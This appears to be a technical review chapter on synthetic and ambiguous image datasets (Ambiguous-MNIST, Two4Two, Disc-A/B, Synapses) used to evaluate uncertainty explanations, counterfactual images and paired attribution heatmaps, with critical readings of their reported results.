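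Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Ambiguous-MNIST, an older dataset from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). It also blends pairs of digits, but its labels come from the predictions of ordinary digit classifiers. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, they recruited 480 people to relabel samples of MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. For each of the ten digits, participants answered whether the picture showed it, with "unsure" as an option. The most popular label differed from the original for about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images and about 3% of the MNIST images. AmbiGuess uses a different labelling method and may do better, but its labels also come from a network, so the 33% figure is a good reason to have people check them before using them to score explanations.

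In tests by Weiss and colleagues, networks trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images ranked the two intended classes highest for 95% of the ambiguous digits and 87% of the ambiguous clothing. For networks trained only on ordinary images, the figures were 32% and 14%. The ambiguous images are therefore also unfamiliar to an ordinary classifier, and a tester who wants to isolate the ambiguity has to include some of them in the training data. Even with mixed training, the networks' predictions for the digits were too uncertain. Their average entropy was 1.22, which is more than two classes can produce, so some of the probability must have gone to other digits.

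### CLUE: the smallest change that removes the doubt

An explanation of uncertainty shows why a model is unsure rather than why it chose a particular class. Work on such explanations largely began with *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020). Its method, CLUE, looks for the smallest change to an input that would make the model certain.

Changing pixels directly works badly. A small step in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest produces a digit covered in what looks like noise, which the model classifies with confidence for no visible reason. CLUE therefore searches the plane of an autoencoder (in practice a space with 20 dimensions for MNIST), so that every candidate looks like a digit. It minimises

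$$L(z) = H(y \mid g(z)) + \lambda \lVert g(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $g(z)$ is the decoded candidate, $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing pixels. The difference between the two images is the explanation, with one colour for strokes to add and another for strokes to remove. LIME can't propose a missing stroke, because it scores only what is already in the picture.

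CLUE could remove the doubt about the digit that is half 1 and half 4 by erasing the faint side stroke to leave a 1 or by strengthening it to make a 4. When Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE several times on the same digits from different starting points, it produced digits of different classes.

To score the method, they trained a generative model on MNIST and treated it as the true source of the data. The model produced artificial digits and gave the correct class probabilities for any image, much like a split label. They could then measure how much each change to an image reduced the true uncertainty and how many pixels it changed. On a combined scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.50 for a method that replaces parts of the image and 0.68 for the direct pixel step. CLUE's lead was less consistent on four tabular datasets, such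 as credit records.

In a small study with people, Antorán and colleagues planted a cause of model uncertainty. They kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s, and removed 520 training images to make 7s with a dash through the stem rare. They did the same for 4s with a closed top. The model was then unsure about such digits at test time. Five graduate students saw examples marked "certain" or "uncertain" and predicted the model's certainty on new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others, who also saw CLUE's changes, reached 88%. Each student answered only ten questions, so this is thin evidence that people can use the explanations. The study concerns only epistemic uncertainty, since a 7 with a dash is still clearly a 7.

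### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, choose an explanation based on the kind of uncertainty a prediction has. One of their measures uses an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic.

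If both networks in an ensemble of two predict 50/50 for the ambiguous digit, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network assigns 100% probability to the clear 4 being a 1 and the other assigns 100% to it being a 4, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's prediction has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

The formula depends on the networks disagreeing. If both give the clear 4 a 50/50 prediction because they learned from the same poor data, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty for an image that has none. The models' outputs don't reveal this mistake, but a label of known entropy does. AmbiGuess's main contribution to testing explanations is to provide a known degree of ambiguity to compare with the model's estimate.

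Zhu and colleagues use the two amounts in a simple rule:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, give no ordinary explanation and report that the model lacks training.
- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, which for them is the most similar training example from another class.
- If both are low, show how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

They tested the rule on ten tabular datasets. Counterfactuals should be closer to the original where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and they were when uncertainty was measured from neighbouring examples, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. This result is partly built into the measure, because an example whose neighbours belong to several classes is bound to have a counterfactual nearby. The correlations were mostly weak with the ensemble formula, and they had the wrong sign on two datasets. The ensemble formula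 did better on feature scores, which became less stable on all ten datasets as aleatoric uncertainty rose.

On MNIST they tested only the rejection of explanations, so the rule has not been tested on a digit that is truly half 1 and half 4. Tests of supervisors by Weiss and colleagues suggest that it is useful to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Weiss and colleagues scored each supervisor by how often it would rank a problem image above an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. Prediction entropy scored 0.97 on ambiguous digits but only 0.79 on clothing shown to a digit classifier. A supervisor designed to detect unfamiliar images scored 0.62 on the digits and 1.00 on the clothing.

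### Which pixels cause the ambiguity?

AmbiGuess doesn't mark the pixels that make an image ambiguous, because a supervisor only has to raise an alarm. This is a serious gap for uncertainty heatmaps, since different methods can reasonably mark different pixels. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) draw one map for missing evidence and another for conflicting evidence, which highlights places that matter to two plausible classes at once. For a photograph of a cat that their network rated about equally as cat and dog, the second map highlighted the face and upper body. On the half-1, half-4 digit, such a map would probably mark the upright stroke that both digits share, while CLUE would mark the side stroke that distinguishes them.

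AmbiGuess could at least supply images whose correct label is split between two classes. When Jeong and colleagues tested their conflict maps on MNIST, they found only five digits with any conflict to explain.

It is difficult to plant a cause of uncertainty in an image's pixels. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) inverted the colours of 25 random patches in MNIST digits. They expected the altered patches to rise in the ranking of what made the model uncertain, but the patches fell on average with all eight combinations of methods they tried. The methods may be at fault, or the model's uncertainty may have come from something other than the patches.

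AmbiGuess offers a more natural way to find the pixels. An experimenter could start at an ambiguous digit's point on the plane, move a little towards the 1s and then towards the 4s, and record which pixels change. Those pixels would show how the generator turns one digit into the other, though the classifier may rely on only some of them.

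## Two4Two, abstract animals with adjustable features

Two4Two is a program that generates pictures of two made-up animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ only in the position of one pair of legs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues used it in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022) to test whether explanations help people identify which features a classifier relies on. The experimenter makes a Two4Two picture ambiguous by setting a single number, whereas AmbiGuess labels how ambiguous a digit is but doesn't mark the pixels responsible.

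### Eight blocks and a sliding pair of legs

Each animal consists of eight blocks, with four in a row for the spine and two at each end for the legs. The legs at one end always stretch outwards. The pair at the other end slides along the spine, and a number from 0 to 1 gives its position. In a Peeky, this number is low and the legs sit close to the middle of the body, so the end of the spine peeks out. In a Stretchy, the number is high and the legs stretch away from the body. Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two classes are equally likely, and people find it hard to see which way the legs point.

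The experimenter can vary everything else separately: the colour of the animal and of the background (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), the animal's position in the picture, and its posture (how it bends and turns). Each can be random or linked to the class.

The team invented animals because people already know too much about real things. Schüßler (spelled Schuessler on the paper) recalls in his doctoral dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, that the group first ran a study with photographs of faces. Participants reasoned from what they knew about faces, and the resulting paper didn't pass peer review. Pasting real objects onto new backgrounds has a different drawback because anyone who sees a dog in a bamboo forest will suspect that the background matters. Nobody has expectations about Peekies, and people learn to recognise them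 in a few minutes.

Sixt and colleagues also chose features that should be difficult for existing methods. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that marks the animal's body could indicate either. Leg position is defined relative to the spine, so methods that compare separate patches, such as ProtoPNet, can't represent it.

### Why the network has a reason to use colour

Because the two classes overlap in leg position, a network has reason to use other features that people might not expect, which an explanation can then reveal. In the dataset for the user study, Stretchies in the overlap are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps predict the class when leg position is ambiguous. The colours gradually even out away from the overlap, which makes the link between colour and class hard to spot by eye.

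Block shape has the opposite pattern. Clear Peekies, with leg positions below 0.45, are mostly cubic, and clear Stretchies, above 0.55, are mostly round. In between, shape is random. Shape therefore correlates with the class across the dataset but adds nothing for someone who can see the leg position:

$$P(\text{Stretchy} \mid \text{legs, shape}) = P(\text{Stretchy} \mid \text{legs})$$

The same equation fails for colour inside the overlap. At a leg position of 0.50, a red animal is more likely to be a Stretchy than a blue one, but a round animal is no more likely to be a Stretchy than a cubic one.

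An ideal classifier would use colour and ignore shape. A real network estimates leg position imperfectly, so shape may still help it. For example, if it estimates a leg position of 0.40 as 0.50, the cubic blocks suggest that the animal is a Peeky.

A network's accuracy doesn't show which features it uses. If leg positions are spread evenly, only about 4% to 8% of the pictures fall in the overlap, depending on how the program draws the two classes. A classifier that read the legs perfectly and ignored colour would have to guess on those pictures, but it would still be 96% to 98% accurate overall. The network Sixt and colleagues trained was 96.7% accurate, so it may or may not have used colour.

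### Changing one feature at a time

To find out, Sixt and colleagues compared the network's outputs for pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature. This avoids the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about cutting pieces out of photographs, because the program renders a complete new picture with no hole in it. (*FunnyBirds* (2023) applies the same idea to whole body parts.) The network has a single logit whose sign gives the class, so its output compares Peeky with Stretchy, and any explanation of that output is contrastive.

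| Feature changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Turning sideways | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

Leg position matters by far the most, flipping the network's prediction on 41.7% of the pairs. If the new position is drawn at random from the full range, it falls on the same side of the middle about half the time, so the maximum is about 50%, even for a network that uses only the legs.

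The last column measures whether a feature pushes the output in a consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the feature. R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that the line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta y_i - \widehat{\Delta y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta y_i - \overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

Here $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the logit for pair $i$, $\widehat{\Delta y}_i$ is the line's prediction and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average change. If making an animal redder always moves the logit towards Stretchy in proportion to the change in colour, R² is 1. If a new background moves the logit towards Stretchy in some pictures and towards Peeky in others, the line is flat and R² is close to 0.

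Without R², the effects of the irrelevant features would be hard to distinguish from the effect of block shape. Bending the animal flips the prediction almost as often as changing its blocks does, and turning the animal moves the logit further than changing the blocks. Sixt and colleagues were surprised that the difference in flips between shape and the unrelated features was so small. We can say that the network uses shape and not posture only because changing the shape moves the logit in a consistent direction.

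A linear fit can miss some systematic influences, though. Suppose a background close to the animal's colour makes the legs harder to see, and so makes the network less certain about both classes. It would shift the logits of Peekies and Stretchies in opposite directions, and R² could be near zero even though the background has a systematic effect.

In the user study, the correct answers were that legs, colour and shape are relevant and background and posture are irrelevant. The answers for legs and colour are well founded. The answers for shape and background depend on what "relevant" means, because the network's output shifts a little when the background changes.

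### A sorted grid, counterfactual images and concepts

The comparison baseline in the study is a grid that shows only 50 pictures and the network's outputs. The pictures are sorted by the network's logit into five columns, from "very certain" for one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other. A viewer can scan across the columns to see which features change with the output.

An earlier version of the grid had 150 pictures. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) showed it to 30 people, using a network trained on data in which colour and rotation were linked to the class. 83% of them recognised that the network used leg position (which the paper calls arm position), 43% found the link with colour and 47% found the link with rotation. The later grid is smaller because the team had noticed in pilot studies that people's attention was limited.

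The counterfactual images come from an invertible neural network, which can run backwards and turn its internal values into a picture. It converts a picture $x$ into a list of values $z$ and computes the logit as $w^Tz + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per value. Adding a multiple of $w$ to $z$ changes the logit by a known amount:

$$w^T(z + \alpha w) + b = (w^Tz + b) + \alpha\, w^Tw$$

If $w^Tw$ is 2 and the logit is −3, for example, a step of $\alpha = 3$ raises the logit to +3 and flips the class. Running the network backwards from $z + \alpha w$ then gives the image for the new logit. Each row of the display shows one animal at five logits, from one class to the other. The classifier generates these images itself, so no second network can add its own features, whereas CLUE needs a separate autoencoder to generate its altered digits.

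The third method finds concepts automatically. An inner layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each cell of an 8 by 8 grid over the picture. Matrix factorisation approximates these lists as mixtures of ten recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. Sixt and colleagues kept the five that correlated best with the logit and illustrated each with example pictures, highlighting the matching regions.

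These concepts correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34), so each accounted for about 4% to 12% of the logit's variation. They also came from layer 342 of the 641 layers that lead to the classifier, so poor results with them could be due to the choice of layer as well as the general approach.

Sixt and colleagues designed the dataset to be hard for heatmaps, so instead of testing ordinary heatmaps they chose two methods that seemed more likely to succeed.

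### What 235 people concluded about the network

Sixt and colleagues preregistered two studies, recording their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. They recruited people with a university degree through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants watched three short videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of five features was relevant or irrelevant to the network and justified each answer in a sentence. Each correct answer earned a £0.40 bonus.

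The first study checked that the grid left room for improvement. Sixt and colleagues recruited 50 people and kept 43 after removing those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Leg position was easy, with 86% correct, but only 49% recognised that colour mattered.

For the second study they recruited 240 people, gave each of them one of the three explanations, and kept 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

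| Explanation | People kept | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

People who studied the concepts did very badly, scoring below 40%. Sixt and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from random answers, but giving the same answer for every feature would also have scored higher. Three of the five features were relevant, so calling them all relevant would score 60%, and calling them all irrelevant would score 40%. Most of the conclusions people drew from the highlighted regions were wrong. About four in five thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were not.

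The overall difference of 3.7 points between the counterfactual images and the grid was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they are equally good. If each person's five answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the counterfactuals could be anywhere from 9 points better to slightly worse.

There are two reasons to be cautious about any small advantage. People shown the same kind of grid scored 73.4% overall in the first study and 80.8% in the second, a bigger difference than that between the grid and the counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues also removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If all the removed people had scored 60%, including them would shrink the gap to about half a percentage point.

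The scores for single features differ more clearly. Counterfactuals helped people recognise the role of the legs and of colour, the feature the designers had made hard to find, but made them worse at dismissing the background as irrelevant. All three differences were statistically significant, though Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons.

### Why the explanations misled people

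With the grid, many people missed the role of colour because they expected a rule without exceptions. One participant dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Changing the leg position typically shifts the logit almost three times as much as changing the colour, so the legs largely determine an animal's column and both colours appear throughout the grid. People who thought in terms of tendencies did better. Counterfactuals make a gradual shift in colour much easier to see because each row starts from one animal and leaves its background and posture almost unchanged.

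The concepts failed largely because of how they were displayed. One participant pointed out that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. Another expected a relevant leg position to show up as highlighted legs and a bit of spine, but found at least the whole animal highlighted in every picture. In all, 38 people wrote that they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently.

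Researchers often recommend concepts as a solution to this problem, as *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) does. This works if the concept has a name, such as "red" or "round", but an unnamed concept shown only as a highlighted region has the same weakness as the heatmaps in the bill and ear filter example.

The counterfactual images misled people for a different reason. Moving along $w$ changed the background very slightly, and 21 participants noticed. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers about it. The other nine decided the change was too faint to matter.

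Sixt and colleagues measured these changes with a second network they had trained to estimate the features from a picture. Between the two ends of a row, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.05, on scales that run roughly from 0 to 1. Schüßler concludes that the counterfactuals represent relevance accurately but communicate it badly, because every feature affects the network's output slightly and slight changes over a large background are easy to notice.

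The measurements support only part of this. Relevant features did change far more than the background. But shape changed more than colour, even though the network relies more on colour by every measure in the earlier table. A user who judged importance by the size of the change would wrongly rank shape above colour, and the yes-or-no questions couldn't show whether participants made this mistake. Shape may have changed more because clear Stretchies in the training data are usually round, so a network that has learned to draw realistic pictures rounds the blocks as it stretches the legs.

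### From coloured blocks to photographs

Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one arrangement of features. A different link might be easier or harder to see, and another layout might suit a method better. The yes-or-no format also limited what they could learn about what people found difficult.

They still expect their results to apply to natural images. Photographs also contain features that share pixels, such as race and gender in a face, and they argue that a method which does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on such photographs too. However, a method that does well on Two4Two could still fail on faces. The argument is also stronger for overlapping features than for concepts in general, because many things in photographs have a specific location and a name, such as a wheel or a beak. Highlighting a wheel tells people much more than highlighting one of eight identical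 blocks.

Later evidence fits this narrower reading. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) includes a study in which 125 people predicted a classifier's answers for photographs. According to Schüßler, who calls it a partial replication, people did about as well with concepts as with example images but took longer. The concepts therefore didn't hurt performance as they had with Two4Two. The photograph study also used named concepts, unlike the Two4Two study.

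### Can anything beat the grid?

Schüßler now regards example images as a serious competitor to other explanations and recommends them to practitioners whenever possible. They are easy to make and don't require access to the model's internals. In his review of user studies with image classifiers, example images repeatedly matched or beat more elaborate methods. Heatmaps helped slightly in his earlier experiment with photographs, where adding them to example images raised people's accuracy at predicting a network's output from 55.1% to 60.7%.

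Studies that leave out example images can make a method look better than it is. Schüßler's review includes an experiment by Mertes and colleagues in which 118 people predicted how a model would classify chest X-rays. Counterfactual images helped them more than heatmaps did, but the experiment had no set of sorted X-rays for comparison, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals were good or the heatmaps were bad.

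Many explanation methods are never tested on users. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a survey in which only about 7% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people. Cost is one obstacle, though not a huge one, since Sixt and colleagues estimate that a study comparing one new method with their grid would cost about £1,400.

The strongest reason to doubt the grid is that participants received a list of five features to judge. Someone inspecting a real classifier has no such list and must think of a feature, such as colour, before checking whether it varies across the columns. Counterfactual images might help more with thinking of features, because they show a feature changing. Researchers could test this by asking people to name the relevant features without prompts.

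The grid may also work less well with more classes. Schüßler suggests sorting the pictures for one pair of classes at a time, but people would then have to inspect many more pictures, and he isn't sure the design would still be effective.

Other researchers have used similar baselines. *VLSlice* (2023) introduces an interactive tool for exploring how models that link pictures and text behave, and compares it with a plain list of images sorted by the model's output. Its designers chose the list because people who work with these models often inspect them that way.

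Sixt and colleagues also called for counterfactuals that change only the relevant features. Later research on this often uses stronger planted links than the one in Two4Two. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses six datasets, one of which, Square, links the brightness of a square to the brightness of the background in 98% of the training pictures. The test pictures break the link, so accuracy on them shows whether a model has learned the square. Using the wrong feature helps a model much more when it trains on Square than when it trains on Two4Two, where colour helps only in a narrow range of leg positions.

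In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) extended the Two4Two program into Blockies, which generates block creatures, some of which have an invented bone disease. A creature is ill if it has at least two symptoms from a list, so no single feature decides the class. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed 40 creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from a network that was wrong about 12 of them. Johnson told some participants that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus. When they had the network's help, these participants took longer than the others to make their diagnoses and followed its wrong advice more often.

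That experiment tested advice without explanations, but Johnson plans to use Blockies to compare explanations based on features, concepts and examples. Blockies may be harder to explain with the sorted grid than Peekies, because an ill creature can have any two of the symptoms, so no single symptom needs to line up with the columns.

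## Disc and Synapses, classes told apart by a count, an absence or a faint texture

Disc-A, Disc-B and Synapses are image datasets whose classes differ in ways that are hard to mark on a picture. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B it depends on which shape is missing, and in Synapses on subtle details of fly brain tissue. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses all three to test a new kind of heatmap and a new way of scoring heatmaps, both of which rely on pairs of matching images from different classes. Two4Two's program can make such a pair by redrawing an animal with one feature changed. No program can redraw a microscope image that way, so Eckstein and colleagues trained a neural network to make the pairs.

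### Triangles, missing shapes and fly synapses

Every Disc-A image contains between one and six triangles. Each has a random position, angle, brightness and grainy texture, and a size between 20% and 40% of the image's 128-pixel width. The program rejects images whose triangles overlap a lot. Removing any one triangle changes the class, so all the triangles matter equally, and so does the empty space where another could appear. Eckstein and colleagues consider it unclear what an ordinary heatmap should highlight here.

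The task has a shortcut. If all six numbers are equally common, a classifier can call a single triangle "odd" and everything else "even" and be right four times out of six. Only a higher accuracy would show that a network does more than this. Eckstein and colleagues trained ResNets that never did better than chance on Disc-A, so all their Disc-A results come from a VGG network, whose accuracy they don't report.

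Each Disc-B image shows two of three shapes (a disc, a triangle and a square), and its class is the missing shape.

The Synapses dataset contains real electron microscope images of synapses in the fruit fly brain. A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell signals to another by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Each image is classed by which of six neurotransmitters the synapse releases, which biologists had identified by chemical labelling. A network can recover the class from the image with high accuracy but human experts can't, so nobody can judge by eye whether a heatmap marks the right place.

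### Why an absence is hard to show on a heatmap

Suppose a network labels a picture "no disc" because its disc filter finds nothing. The filter's feature map is zero everywhere. Grad-CAM multiplies this map by a weight and gets zero, however much the filter matters to the decision. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives zero to every black background pixel, including those where a disc could have been. With LIME, greying out an empty patch doesn't make a disc appear. All three methods attribute the decision only to what is in the picture, so they tend to mark the triangle and the square.

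Marking those shapes isn't necessarily wrong, though. Since every Disc-B image has exactly two shapes, "no disc" means the same as "a triangle and a square", and a network may recognise the class that way. The square distinguishes "no disc" from "no square", since both classes have a triangle, and a contrastive heatmap could mark it without any generated image. A purer test of absence would compare pictures of a triangle alone with pictures of a triangle and a disc.

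### A matching picture instead of a black one

DAC (discriminative attribution from counterfactuals), the method of Eckstein and colleagues, starts with a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to translate images between two classes without matched examples. One generator turns class $i$ into class $j$ and another does the reverse, while two more networks learn to detect generated images. Translating an image to the other class and back has to roughly reproduce the original, which discourages unnecessary changes, such as altering the orientation of a synapse.

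Eckstein and colleagues use the classifier only to filter the generated images, keeping those it assigns to the new class with a probability of at least 0.8. Adjusting the pixels directly would be simpler, but the prediction might change for no visible reason, as with CLUE's digits. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, call such images adversarial examples.

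The real image $x_R$ and its counterfactual image $x_C$ now form a pair. In integrated gradients, the path between them replaces the usual fade from black:

$$\text{D-IG}_k(x_R, x_C) = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\big(x_R + \alpha(x_C - x_R)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

Here $k$ is a pixel and $f_j$ is the probability of the counterfactual's class. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.92, the pixel scores sum to 0.90. Any pixel that the generator didn't change has $x_C - x_R = 0$ and scores zero, which removes everything the two images have in common. A pixel that is black in only one of the images can now have a nonzero score.

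Eckstein and colleagues adapted four other methods in a similar way. Paired Grad-CAM, for example, multiplies gradients by the difference between the feature maps of an image and its counterfactual. If the counterfactual of a "no disc" image contains a disc, the disc filter responds to it, so the difference is not zero and the map shows where the disc is missing.

### Copying pixels back until the prediction returns

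To score a heatmap, Eckstein and colleagues copy its highest-scoring pixels from the real image into the counterfactual. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for copied pixels and 0 elsewhere, this gives a hybrid image:

$$x_H = m \cdot x_R + (1-m)\cdot x_C$$

The classifier puts the counterfactual in class $j$. Its prediction should return to class $i$ once the copied area includes the features that matter. The change in prediction is

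$$\Delta f(x_H) = f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)$$

They then lower the threshold step by step, so that the mask grows to cover the entire image, and plot this change against the mask's share of the image, $s$. The DAC score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{DAC} = \int_0^1 \Delta f(s)\,ds$$

The reported score is an average over all images and class pairs. If the full probability returned as soon as the mask covered 10% of the image, the score would be about 0.9. If it returned at a steady rate as the mask grew, the score would be about 0.5.

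The same procedure selects the mask to show to a user by minimising $|m| - \Delta f(x_H)$. For example, a mask that covers 5% of the image and restores 0.90 of the probability has a value of −0.85, so it is chosen over one that covers 30% and restores 0.95, which has a value of −0.65.

### Paired maps against ordinary ones

The table gives the DAC scores for VGG networks. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the ordinary method and the second is for its paired version. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for an image with those for a reference image, and guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. The "plain difference" baseline subtracts one image of the pair from the other and does not use the classifier.

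| Map | Disc-A | Disc-B | Synapses | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain difference | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.43 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Input × gradient | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.28 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
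| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.48 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.78 |

Every method scores higher with the pair than without it. On Disc-B, ordinary integrated gradients scores 0.48, the same as a random map, and the paired version scores 0.91. But the plain difference also scores 0.91, so the classifier's gradients added nothing measurable to what the generator supplied. On Synapses, ordinary Grad-CAM scores 0.28, below the 0.41 of a random map, and the best paired method, DeepLIFT, scores 0.79.

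*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which tests heatmaps for programs that detect fake review photographs, accepts a heatmap only if it beats the best control that ignores the model, by a margin whose confidence interval excludes zero. By this rule, the paired methods would have to beat both the plain difference and the random map. None beats both on MNIST, and only paired Grad-CAM does on the two Disc sets, by 0.05 and 0.04. On Synapses, paired DeepLIFT beats the plain difference by 0.16 and paired integrated gradients by 0.12, while the other three are within 0.02 of it and Grad-CAM is slightly below it. Eckstein and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small margins could be due to chance.

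Synapses is therefore the only dataset where the classifier's gradients clearly did better than a comparison of the two pictures. A likely reason is that the generator changes things in a synapse that the classifier ignores. Image generators often change more than they need to. Kuturin and colleagues compared 368 photographs before and after AI tools edited a marked region. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region, but for another it was 0.19%.

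Ordinary Grad-CAM's score of 0.80 on Disc-B suggests that a heatmap of a single image can work even when a shape is missing. But a map can score high here without singling out the shape that matters. Suppose a square has sides 30% of the image's width, so it covers 9% of the image, and the generator turns it into a disc on the same spot. A map that marks only the square can score about 0.91, and one that also marks an equally large triangle can still score about 0.82.

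So the 0.48 for integrated gradients probably means its map did worse than marking both shapes would have. With a ResNet, its score on Disc-B fell to 0.26, while a random map scored 0.47. A score that low suggests the map ranked the decisive pixels near the bottom. Eckstein and colleagues don't explain why.

### Does the score favour the paired methods?

The paired methods have an unfair advantage over ordinary methods because they receive the same counterfactual that the score later uses. In a Disc-A picture with three triangles, the generator can make the number even by erasing any one of them or by drawing a fourth. If it erases the one on the left, the prediction returns only when the mask covers that triangle. An ordinary map that gives all three triangles equal credit may be perfectly faithful, but it can't show which one the generator erased. If the generator draws a fourth triangle,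 the mask has to cover a spot that is blank in the real picture. A paired map finds the right spot by subtraction in both cases. Grad-CAM's score of 0.43 on Disc-A, below that of a random map, is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM.

Comparisons between the paired methods and the plain difference avoid this problem because they all use the same pair. For a fair comparison with ordinary maps, a tester could train another generator and use its counterfactuals only for scoring.

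Testers can also score maps against a difference they planted themselves. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) does this with synthetic images, dividing the area shared by the map and the planted region by the total area they cover. A method based on generated counterfactuals scored 91.4% and Grad-CAM scored 30.7%. This suggests that counterfactual methods can also win on a score that doesn't depend on generated pairs. However, the measure penalises Grad-CAM for its coarse grid, and the classifier may not have used the whole planted region.

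The DAC score leaves out every image whose translation failed, which Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge may bias the results. They add that generators of this kind often learn only some of the possible changes, so a feature that the classifier relies on may not appear in any pair.

For the remaining images, only the classifier under study is used to check the translation, so a counterfactual could pass because of a quirk in that network. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) describes a check that DAC lacks, in which three independent classifiers assessed generated changes to images of tumour tissue. The predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction.

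The score also depends on how realistic the hybrids are. Copying pixels from a matching image leaves no hole, but a small mask may copy only part of a triangle, making it unclear whether the hybrid's triangle count is odd or even. Eckstein and colleagues blur the edges of their masks to hide the seams, but this doesn't fix the partial triangles. The score averages over all mask sizes, so it includes hybrids with partial shapes.

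### What the synapse classifier was looking at

The best evidence for the paired maps comes from their use in biology. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network on three-dimensional images of synapses. On neurons not seen in training, its average accuracy was 87% for individual synapses. To check that the network wasn't recognising a synapse's location or origin, they also held out whole brain regions and groups of developmentally related neurons, and accuracy remained high.

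To find out what the network used, they first tried ordinary heatmaps, but the highlighted areas were too large and variable to interpret. They suspected the heatmaps were marking distractors, such as the orientation of the synapse or the thickness of the tissue slice. So they switched to paired DeepLIFT and inspected the real images next to their counterfactuals.

They kept only differences that appeared in both directions of translation. For example, turning a synapse that releases GABA into one that releases acetylcholine brightened the cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells, and the reverse translation darkened it. They found at least one such feature for every pair of neurotransmitters. Some were changes of less than a pixel in the diameter of the vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter, and would be nearly impossible to spot without a matched pair of images.

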